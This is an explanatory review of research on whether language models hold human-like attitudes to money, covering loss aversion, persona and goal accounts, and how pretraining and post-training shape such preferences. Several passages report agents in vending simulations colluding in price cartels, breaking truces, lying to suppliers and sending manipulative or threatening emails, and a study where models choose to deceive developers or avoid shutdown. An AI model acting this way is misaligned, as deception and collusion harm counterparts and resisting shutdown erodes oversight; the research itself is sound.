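# Human attitudes to money in language models

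## What it would mean for a language model to value money

Economists have studied how people handle money for decades and found that they often don't simply try to make the most of it. People mind losing ten dollars more than they enjoy winning ten. They ask more for a mug they own than they would pay to get one, and many will give up part of a sum so that a stranger gets a fairer share. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to write from text written by people. Researchers have tried the same experiments on these models, and the answers often look human, though it is much less clear what they are evidence of.

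Two results from 2026 show how hard it is to tell how a language model values money. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to divide a pot of money with another player who could not punish a low offer, and most of the models leaned towards an even split. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, under a prompt stating that only the final bank balance counts. In a version with rival machines, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 broke eleven truces with its competitors, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). These results come from different models, so they don't show that a single model behaves both ways. Still, both kinds of conduct come from the same kind of system, and it is unclear which of them, if either, reflects how such a system values money.

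Payments, fines and forfeited deposits can influence an AI agent's behavior only if the agent considers money when it makes choices. If it does so only because of instructions in a prompt, or only when the model plays a particular character, whoever writes the next prompt can remove the incentive.

### How a model comes to choose anything

Developers build a model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, they run a vast body of mostly human writing through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it is given, such as a half-written recipe.

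A language model needs to learn more than grammar to predict text well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue the story, a base model has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda does not know. The same is true of characters' attitudes to money. A model continuing a story about a man selling his late father's car will predict better if it expects him to ask too much for it. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas.

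Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and train the model to make the Assistant's responses helpful and accurate. Some of this training uses people's ratings of the answers. Some of it rewards the model for solving problems, which produces reasoning models that work through a problem step by step before answering. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines one of the many characters that pretraining made available. On this view, the Assistant is the default persona, which the model adopts when a prompt assigns no other role.

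That picture may be incomplete, as its proponents acknowledge. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter companion to the essay, raises the possibility that post-training also gives models goals that belong to no character, and that longer post-training will make future models less persona-like. So a finding about the money habits of a 2023 chatbot may not hold for a model with several times as much post-training.

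An agent is a model connected to tools and left running. The model writes an action, such as an email to a supplier. Software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next action. A simulated year in Vending-Bench takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, compared with one reply in a sharing game, so an early decision can help or hurt the agent many times later in the run.

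### Four things that look alike on the page

If a model is asked how most people would respond to a coin toss that wins them $15 or loses them $10, a good answer is that many would refuse. That answer shows knowledge about people, but it doesn't show that the model itself has an attitude to money, just as a historian's account of the Dutch tulip craze doesn't show that the historian wants tulips.

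When a model is asked whether it would take the toss itself, a refusal is a choice like the human one. But the choice is hard to separate from the model's knowledge about people, because the model can use that knowledge to choose. Cook and colleagues saw signs of this. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. But acceptance has no bearing on the game it was playing, where a refusal leaves the whole pot with the player who made the offer. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, a better-known game in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Google's Gemma 3 offered next to nothing, and its explanation was that the other player would probably prefer something to nothing. A model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its choice. Even so, the generous offer and the selfish one both came with reasoning that fits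 the ultimatum game, which looks more like recall than like an attitude.

A model may also pursue money because its task requires it. Philosophers say that a thing has terminal value for someone who wants it for itself, and instrumental value for someone who wants it for what it brings. For most people money is instrumental, because it brings food, safety and standing. It is instrumental for the vending agent too, but only because a high balance is how its instructions define success. If the instructions defined success as the number of satisfied customers instead, the agent should care about the balance only as far as it helps satisfy them.

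A model that wanted money for its own sake might accumulate it when neither its instructions nor any later use explained why. For example, an agent assigned to book flights might collect refunds in an account nobody asked it to fill and never spend them. Even then, one would want to rule out that the model had slipped into playing a miser. A large balance in Vending-Bench is not evidence that a model wants money for its own sake, because the prompt already explains the balance.

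Whether a language model gives money a consistent weight in its choices is a separate question from whether it feels anything, and experiments can look for that weighting. Cook and colleagues say that models do not want anything because they are not sentient, but they still look for it. They use revealed preference, a method from economics that infers what an agent values from its choices, provided those choices are consistent enough with one another.

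### Money that nobody pays out

One prompt in that study offers a pot of $510 that doesn't exist. The model replies with a number between 0 and 1, the researchers record it, and no money changes hands. The same is true of almost any experiment in which a model "wins $10", since a model normally owns nothing and has nothing to buy.

Experimental economists usually pay human subjects according to their choices, because people can claim to be generous without giving anything up. Hypothetical answers are a greater concern with models. A person asked about an imaginary $510 can at least draw on experience of paying for rent and groceries, while a model has only other people's descriptions of that experience. An even split therefore shows how the model answers a question about sharing, but not what it would give up. Selfish answers need the same caution, since Gemma 3 gained nothing by keeping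 the whole pot.

Hypothetical money also makes a standard check on consistency harder to interpret. Cook and colleagues found that the size of the pot made no meaningful difference to the offers, and they count this as a sign of consistent preferences. They may be right, but one would also expect indifference to the amount when nothing is at stake, since $5 and $5,000 are then just different numbers in the prompt. Losses are even harder to interpret, because a person who loses $50 had $50 to begin with, whereas a model's starting wealth has to be supplied in the prompt, and its answer may not take that into account.

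This comes in degrees. The vending agent's dollars are simulated, but within the simulation they buy stock and pay a $2 daily fee. If an agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, its run ends. So the agent has a reason to guard its cash even if only the final score matters to it.

A few experiments use real money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to generate profits. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, models come up with their own businesses and compete to make a real profit. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 and a US bank account per business (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen businesses lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but ranked first because it lost the least, an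 average of $89 per business.

Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, which could reflect a dislike of losses. It could also reflect a helpful assistant's ordinary caution, since Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service. Or Astra may have correctly calculated that the advertisements would not pay for themselves. The money never belonged to Astra. Using real dollars removes the doubt that the sums are just words, but it does not show that a loss matters to the model.

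### Three accounts of the same choice

In this version of the earlier coin toss, the model starts with $10. Researchers use λ (lambda) for the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. With λ = 1, the toss is worth ½ × 15 − ½ × 10 = +$2.50, so it is worth taking. With λ = 2, the $10 loss counts double, so the toss is worth −$2.50 and is worth refusing. If a model refuses the toss, what explains the refusal?

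A language model may have a stable valuation of money, meaning a disposition to weigh money the same way across wordings, roles, tasks and stakes. Something in the model then works like a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of about 2, and the model will refuse the same coin toss even if the prompt relabels the dollars as tokens, sets the scene in a bank, or gives the model the role of a day trader.

The refusal may instead belong to a persona the model is imitating. In that case, the model produced what a careful assistant would say, and each character it can play has its own λ. If asked to play a day trader, it would give the opposite answer.

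Alternatively, the model may be calculating how to reach an assigned goal, in which case it has no meaningful λ. If it has $10 and is told to finish with at least $5, it should refuse the toss, because losing would leave it with nothing. If it is told to finish with at least $20, it should take the toss, because refusing would leave it at $10, short of its goal.

The accounts also part ways over other changes an experimenter can make:

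| What changes | Stable valuation | Imitated persona | Calculation toward an assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, with the same payoffs | The choice stays put | The choice moves if the new wording suggests a different speaker or setting | The choice moves only if the new wording changes what counts as success |
| Role | The weight on money stays put | The choice follows the character | The choice follows whatever goal comes with the role |
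| Stakes | One set of weights fits small and large sums | The model does what that character would do with such a sum | The amount matters only where it changes the best route to the goal |
| Opponent | Actions adapt to the opponent's likely replies, and the weights behind them stay put | The model treats a friend or a rival as the character would | Agreements last while they pay |

A valuation of money is stable if the weight given to money stays the same, even when behaviour changes. This weight is harder to measure than behaviour because an experimenter has to infer it from what the player does. For example, a player who cares only about his own money will offer nothing when the other side has no say, but with the same values he may offer nearly half when the other side can refuse and leave both with nothing.

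Many results also fit more than one account. Some of the models that Cook and colleagues tested suggested an offer near zero when the prompt made them advisers to the player, and an offer near half when it made them the player. This fits the persona account, since advisers are supposed to look after their clients, but it fits the goal account equally well, since an adviser's role includes a goal. The two accounts are even harder to separate with the vending prompt, which first casts the model as Charles Paxton, an autonomous agent who manages vending machines, and then states that only the balance counts. If the model turns ruthless, either the character or the target could be the cause.

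The goal cannot be the whole explanation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against rivals. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times in the same job, though it continued to lie to suppliers. Misconduct is not the usual behavior either. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) classified 2,583 emails between competing vending agents and flagged 12.6% of them for false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade such conduct. The other 87% do not refute the goal explanation, because honesty may have been more profitable most of the time. But Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had the same goal, so some of the difference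 in their behavior must come from the models themselves.

### A character can have steady values

The stable-valuation account and the persona account can both be true. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by what persists across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still be the same person with the same values. On this definition a persona must be steady, and an Assistant that weighed losses twice as heavily as gains, however the choice was worded, would be a character with a stable valuation.

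There is some evidence that such characters form early and persist through later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines directions in a model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken a character trait when researchers push the activity along them. In OLMo-3, an open model, these directions were already present 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and they still largely worked after post-training. The study covers only four traits, but it suggests that post-training reshapes traits the model already has rather than just covering them up.

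Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, point out that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona and not to the model. They studied choices between tasks, not sums of money. When a prompt called up an "evil" persona, its preferences were mildly opposed to the Assistant's, yet the two personas partly shared the internal representation of what was worth choosing. If money works in a similar way, the mechanism for valuing it could stay the same across personas while the values it assigns change. An experimenter who tests only the default Assistant could then measure the same λ across a hundred wordings and still not know whether it would hold under a prompt that asks for a reckless gambler.

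## How human attitudes to money enter a model during pretraining

A base model has never owned anything, so if it tends to refuse a bet on a coin toss, it must have learned that tendency in training. Much of its training text is about decisions, such as selling a house too early, turning down a warranty or lending money to a brother-in-law who never repaid it. Training on such text can give the model a pattern of choices that later appears in its responses to a prompt.

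### From reported choices to a model's choices

Suppose the training text contains a hundred passages in which someone can take a toss that wins $15 or loses $10, and in seventy of them the person says no. Just before the decision, the model gives some probability p to a refusal and 1 − p to an acceptance. Its penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next, so over the hundred passages its average penalty is

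−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

The penalty is smallest when p = 0.7. It does not depend on the toss's average value of $2.50, so training pushes the model to refuse as often as people in the text do, whether or not refusing is sensible.

Real collections of text contain many different risky choices rather than a hundred copies of one bet. For example, farmers refuse to switch crops, and forum posters argue about extended warranties. A model can't memorise all of these separately, so training favours any summary that predicts many of them at once. If people in the text mostly refuse bets once the possible loss is more than half the possible gain, one simple summary is to count losses double. This is equivalent to λ = 2, even if no sentence in the text mentions loss aversion, and it also covers bets that nobody has written about.

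A prompt elicits the pattern in the same way. If a base model finishes a story in which an ordinary office worker hears the offer, it will write a refusal about as often as such stories contain one. If the same offer appears on a page that looks like a poker forum, the rate should fall, because people on poker forums refuse it less often. So pretraining on its own should produce many values of λ, as the persona account predicts. Base models do seem to keep much of this variety. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reviews work in which they predict people's opinions far better than tuned models do.

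### A skewed record of what people do

Writers leave out most of what people do with money. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes the general problem, called reporting bias. People rarely write down what everyone already knows, so text overrepresents remarkable events and underrepresents ordinary ones. Text about money should therefore include many lottery wins and bankruptcies, but few accounts of someone comparing two kettles and buying the cheaper one. A model could match how often people make a particular choice about money in its training text and still be wrong about how often they make it in real life.

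Large models can correct for some reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models such as PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects. Smaller models were known to exaggerate the unusual, but very large ones overcame certain kinds of reporting bias. Colour is an easy case, however, because a banana has one usual colour that a model can infer from many indirect mentions, while there is no single usual answer to a small bet.

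The training text also contains classic behavioural experiments, often with the expected results, so a model may give a human-looking answer because it recognises the question. To test this, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) ran several versions of well-known psychology experiments on language models. The versions differed in whether the prompt named the experiment or presented the task as routine work, and in whether it used the textbook material or invented content with the same structure.

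The clearest result came from Asch's conformity experiment, which tests whether a subject will go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83% of trials with the textbook lines and in 39% of trials with invented symbols in place of the lines. The model seems to have been reproducing a result from its training data, although the name may also have hinted at what the experimenter wanted.

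One of the experiments involved money and tested for the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to keep funding a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. This is probably one of the most written-about mistakes in economics, yet Bose found no trace of it in gpt-oss-120B, with or without the name. So text about a bias does not always make a model show the bias. However, Bose tested only one model, after post-training, which may have removed a bias that the base model had.

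Memorised experiments can't explain every human-like pattern either. For *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote new scenarios that models could not have seen in training. Each offered three options with equal average payoffs and different amounts of risk. In one, a coach has two minutes left in a championship game. Five models chose the riskiest play 0.8% of the time when the score was tied and 85.6% of the time when the team was 15 points behind. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk, predicts this kind of switch because it holds that people gamble more when they face losses. The pattern vanished when Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices as bare mathematics. He concludes that the models acquired the bias along with the language.

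The sports result, though, may simply reflect the models trying to win the game. A team that is 15 points down with two minutes left ought to gamble, because a safe play leaves it losing. In the scenario closest to money, a business merger, the models chose the safe option about equally often whether the prompt described gains (62%) or losses (66%). In a scenario about changing careers, they took *less* risk when facing losses. Language clearly affects these choices, but Payne's scenarios don't show that models absorbed one general attitude to loss.

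### Loss aversion from arithmetic alone

A model may acquire human attitudes to money even without training on stories about people. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a very small model, Arithmetic-GPT, solely on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. It has about 10 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), thousands of times fewer than a chatbot. The equations were the kind used to calculate the average payoff of a gamble. In one version, the amounts and probabilities appeared about as often as they do in real life, and the amounts followed a pattern that earlier researchers had found in debits from British bank accounts.

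The researchers then froze the model, fed it gambles from earlier experiments on people and recorded its internal activity. A regression on that activity explained 70.8% of the variance in people's choices in the largest dataset, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory. A regression on the internal activity of Llama 3, a full-sized language model that read the gambles in words, explained 66.2%. When Zhu and colleagues reduced Arithmetic-GPT's internal representation of amounts to a single scale, the scale was steeper for losses than for gains, with a best-fitting λ of 1.4.

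Arithmetic-GPT never made any choices, so this does not mean that it dislikes losing money. The predictions came from a regression fitted to human choices, and the λ describes the shape of a summary of the model's internals. Training on lifelike amounts also made little difference to the predictions, since a version trained on evenly spread numbers still explained 69.3% of the variance. The lifelike amounts mattered more for the human-like shape of the scale, which was weaker in that version.

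Ordinary pretraining text is full of prices, wages and bills as well as stories. Some of what looks like an attitude copied from people could come from how often different sums appear in that text. Counting passages about people who are reluctant to gamble would miss this source.

### Does later training create the bias or uncover it?

If models absorb these patterns in pretraining, base models should show them, but at first they seemed not to. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained on example requests paired with good answers. In one test, the model chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000, worth $3,200 on average, and $3,000 for certain. Many people take the certain $3,000. When both chances are a quarter as large, 20% for the $4,000 and 25% for the $3,000, people tend to switch to the $4,000.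 Economists call this the certainty effect. The bias score is the share of $3,000 choices in the first version minus the share in the second, so 0 means no effect.

The original GPT-3 scored 0.00, while two later versions with more training scored 0.24 and 0.67. Mistral-7B rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning. Google's T5 rose from 0.09 to 0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on these scores, tuning looks like the source of the bias.

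But a base model can also score zero because it isn't really answering. In another of the tests, GPT-3 picked the last option nearly every time, whatever it was. The researchers also put a few unrelated questions and answers before the real question to show the format. Base Mistral's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about what its tuned version scored without them. The other base models' scores stayed low. So at least one base model already had the pattern before tuning, and showed it once the examples indicated what sort of document it was in. *Instructed to Bias* left open whether the biases begin in pretraining.

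Two years later, three of the same researchers ran a better experiment, described in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and an assistant, and Flan is a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, and Google had tuned T5 on Flan. The researchers repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and some starting values, for a total of twelve tuned models.

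They then measured 32 biases in each model. For 30 of these they used an existing test with 1,000 cases per bias, most set in a workplace. In a typical case, a quality-assurance manager has to decide what share of the equipment to assign to a new testing procedure. A second version adds a nudge, such as first asking whether the share should exceed 74%. The bias score compares the model's answers to the two versions and runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's answer moved in the direction people's answers usually do.

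The next step was to compare the models' lists of 32 scores. If bias comes from the instruction data, models tuned on Tulu-2 should have similar scores whichever base model they were built on. If it comes from pretraining, the OLMo models should have similar scores however they were trained afterwards. The silhouette score measures this grouping by comparing a model's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and is near 0 when they overlap.

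Grouping the models by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the pretraining score was statistically significant. When the researchers compared the models scenario by scenario, using thousands of numbers per model, the scores were closer, at 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, and both were significant. The pattern also held in six models that other teams had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, with scores of 0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for instruction data.

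Pretraining matters more than instruction data in this comparison, but not by a wide margin. A silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily. On average, two models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer together than two with different pretraining, while sharing instruction data made them about 4% closer. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than the training text. The replication with Llama 2 and Mistral reduces this problem because those two are much more alike. However, six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the best split would match the pretraining split by chance one time in ten. All four base models are small, and none is newer than early 2024.

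A bigger problem is that most of the 32 biases, such as stereotyping, hindsight and the bandwagon effect, are unrelated to money. The biases in the table most closely related to money do not follow the overall pattern. Each number in the table is an average over three seeds. Mental accounting means treating money differently according to arbitrary categories, such as bonus and salary.

| Bias | OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 | OLMo tuned on Flan | T5 tuned on Tulu-2 | T5 tuned on Flan |
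|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Loss aversion depends on the instruction data. Both base models show some after training on Tulu-2, and neither does after training on Flan. The certainty effect depends more on the base model, with T5 scoring higher than OLMo on either dataset. The endowment effect is negative for both models on both datasets, so on average they did the reverse of what people do. T5's average of −0.18 comes from three seeds that ranged from 0.34 to −0.51.

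The original OLMo, which its developers had tuned on Tulu-2, scored −0.02 for loss aversion. For the endowment effect it scored −0.01, compared with −0.55 in the table. This is evidence against Tulu-2's conversations having taught both models an assistant's caution about losses. Itzhak and colleagues used a method that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, and for these biases it did not reproduce the original model. So the experiment supports pretraining as a source of a model's biases in general, but provides very little evidence about where its attitudes to money come from.

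Newer evidence is mixed. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested how easily a misleading hint, such as a suggested answer, changes a model's answer. Four of five base models changed their answers only 0.2–4% as often as their tuned versions. Their internal activity also showed little sign of this tendency, which is evidence against the idea that tuning only brings out a tendency that was already there.

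The exception was the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B, possibly because Qwen's developers used earlier, already tuned models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Even if an attitude in a model like this came from pretraining, it may have come from a trained assistant rather than from human writers.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) found that the base versions of Qwen 3 judged questions about economic cause and effect more accurately when the true answer favoured government intervention. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points before instruction tuning and 16.4 after it, so the leaning was already present and tuning enlarged it. This finding concerns beliefs about the economy rather than what a model would do with $10. If the developers of Qwen 3 also used tuned models to prepare its pretraining text, the base model's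 slant may come partly from those models rather than entirely from people.

Pretraining can also influence a model indirectly. Much post-training uses a reward model to score the model's answers, and developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the scores reflect values from that pretrained model, although enough data on human preferences can reduce this effect. So a tendency to be cautious with money could come from the reward model even if the model being trained had no such tendency.

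### Copying an attitude from the prompt

Researchers can also skip training and describe the human behaviour in the prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, did this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that these were equal in value but that people preferred, for instance, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units in one or the other.

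The models adopted people's preference. When the sure payment was 10, 37.5% of runs accepted it in the currency people liked and rejected it in the other. When it was only 5, so that following people's preference meant giving up half the money, 17% still did so. In a second study, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The two currencies were equal in value, so anyone would choose the larger amount, and the choice is no evidence that people liked Tenits better. The models still copied the supposed preference about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o treated the choice as evidence of a preference for Tenits in all of its answers.

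In the third study, which was about losses, the models read about a fictitious experiment in which people could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7 on a coin toss. The models then decided whether to accept the same tosses themselves. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated λ from the point at which a model stopped accepting. If it took the toss at a $4 loss and refused at $5, for example, λ was the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35. GPT-4o's λ averaged about 1.24 when the people in the fictitious experiment disliked losses and 1.07 when they were happy to gamble. Qwen's λ was 1.74 in the first case and about 0.93 in the second.

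Qwen's scores suggest that it copied the reported answers almost line by line. By the same formula, someone who followed the majority on each toss would score 1.75 in the first story and 0.93 in the second, if the toss on which people split evenly counts as accepted. Whether the story described 10,583 people or 43 made no real difference to either model's answers, although a careful reader would trust the smaller sample less and rely more on their own judgement.

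In the last study, the models read abstracts of real papers on loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without any paper and 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people, with an average λ of 1.96 across 150 studies. With the full paper, it was 1.52. After an abstract reporting almost no loss aversion, from a paper Yechiam had co-written, it was 1.04. Qwen's λ rose much less, to only 1.17 after the abstract on strong loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about human bias could become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models.

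That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which was a paper about people who dislike losses, so a model that answers as those people would is following instructions. The run without a paper had no such instruction, so the rise from 1.09 to 1.79 combines the effects of the text and of being told to rely on it. The studies with invented currencies and fictitious gamblers are better evidence of copying because they did not include that instruction.

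None of the four studies tests pretraining, since they put the text in the prompt and didn't change the models' weights. They show that a model can pick up an attitude from its prompt, which is the last step in the mechanism, but not whether training on the same text would have a lasting effect.

GPT-4o's score of 1.09 without the abstract is, if anything, a reason to doubt that descriptions of loss aversion in pretraining data make a model loss-averse. Its training data almost certainly included many such descriptions. If they had the same effect as the abstract, the model should already have been clearly loss-averse. But its score is close to the 1.10 of a player who weighs gains and losses equally and rejects only tosses with an expected value of zero or less. Either descriptions of a bias have a much weaker effect in pretraining than in a prompt, or later training removed the effect.

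### Changing the text and training again

The most direct test is to change the pretraining text and see whether the model's choices change. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for a different kind of behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the text contained about AI systems. The models then answered questions in which an AI could act as its developers intended or do something else, such as deceive them or avoid being shut down.

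The base model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of made-up documents in which AI systems behaved well, the rate fell to 9%. It also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which nobody had written matching documents, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. After identical post-training, the rate was 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and 9% for the one trained with the added documents. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the base model's rate only from 45% to 51%, but after post-training that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

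A version of this experiment for money would add documents in which people turn down good bets, and compare the model's λ with that of an otherwise identical model trained without them. The choice of characters could matter a great deal. Tice and colleagues' documents were about AI systems, and their prompts told the model that it was an AI assistant. A model trained on many stories about cautious people might learn that people are cautious but that computers calculate the expected value. Testing stories about people and stories about AI systems separately would show whether a human attitude carries over to the Assistant.

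None of these experiments traces a choice about money to particular documents, or follows λ through the saved stages of a model's pretraining, as the persona-vector study did with four character traits in OLMo-3. But talkie-1930-13b, a model that *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used to study moral judgements, would be a useful test subject. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English published before 1930, including novels, newspapers and advice on thrift, but nothing by the psychologists who described loss aversion half a century later. If it turned down the $15-or-$10 toss as often as a modern base model of similar size, its refusals could hardly come from psychology textbooks' accounts of loss aversion.

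## How later training changes those attitudes

Suppose a base model refuses the $15-or-$10 toss 70% of the time, because people in its pretraining text do. Its developers then post-train it on example answers, human ratings and, for many recent models, math and programming problems. Very little of this training is about coin tosses, but any of it can change how often the model refuses one.

### How ratings tilt a choice

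*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes how developers train a language model on ratings. They ask people to rank different answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these rankings to predict which answers people prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

People may rate an answer highly even if they wouldn't make that choice themselves. Someone who would keep most of a $510 windfall, for example, may still rate an assistant's answer higher if it proposes an even split. Training on ratings therefore pushes a model towards what people approve of, which may differ from what they do.

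Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If training balances the reward against this penalty perfectly, the result is

π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Here x is a possible answer, π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and r(x) is its score from the reward model. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the model move further from the starting model. π\*(x) is the answer's probability after training. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to divide each result by the total, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

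For example, a base model that has to share a sum of money might offer 50%, 30% or 10% of it, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The reward model scores these offers 1, 0 and −1, and β is 0.5.

| Offer | Probability before | exp(r/β) | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 7.39 | 2.96 | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

After training, the average offer rises from 34% to about 47%, and the low offer nearly disappears. The starting model was equally likely to offer 30% or 50%, but the trained model is about seven times as likely to offer 50% as 30%.

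Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the model when β is small. If the even split scored only 0.1 more than the 30% offer, the odds of the model choosing it over that offer would be multiplied by 1.2 with β at 0.5, but by 7.4 with β at 0.05. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a small majority among raters can become a strong preference in the model in this way.

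Under the formula, an inherited attitude survives if the reward model gives refusing and accepting the toss the same score. Their relative odds then stay the same, and the model still refuses 70% of the time. An answer that starts with zero probability also stays at zero, however much raters would like it. Real training only approximates the formula, and it usually starts from a model that has already had some instruction tuning, which may have changed the 70% before the ratings come in.

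It is fairly easy to guess which split of a sum raters would approve of. It is harder to guess which answer they would prefer on the toss, because some may prefer a prudent refusal and others an answer that works out the average gain of $2.50 and accepts. The formula therefore doesn't show whether ratings make a model more or less willing to take risks.

### Predicting people before and after post-training

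In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions, which they call aligned. They tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale. The other games were a price negotiation and two repeated matrix games, in which each player chooses between two moves and a table gives the payoffs.

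The researchers gave each model the rules and the transcript up to the moment of a person's decision, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. In each pair of a base model and a post-trained model, the one whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions won. The researchers left out pairs in which either model put too little probability on valid answers or both predicted poorly. Of the remaining 235 comparisons across the four kinds of game, base models won 213 and post-trained models won 22.

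The result reversed for simpler decisions. Post-trained models won 57 to 14 on matrix games played only once, and 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries with no opponent. They also did better in the first round of the longer games.

| Human decisions | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
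| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, round one | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Persuasion, round one | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Negotiation, round one | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards normative behaviour, meaning behaviour that theory prescribes or society approves of. In a one-shot game, people's choices were fairly close to the theory, correlating at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. Over many rounds, people retaliate, return favours and remember who lied to them, but raters are unlikely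 to reward an assistant for holding a grudge.

The prompt format doesn't explain the result. Base models still won about five times as often when both models received plain text and when both received the post-trained model's chat format. Asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained ones. General damage from post-training doesn't explain the result either, because it should have made the models worse everywhere.

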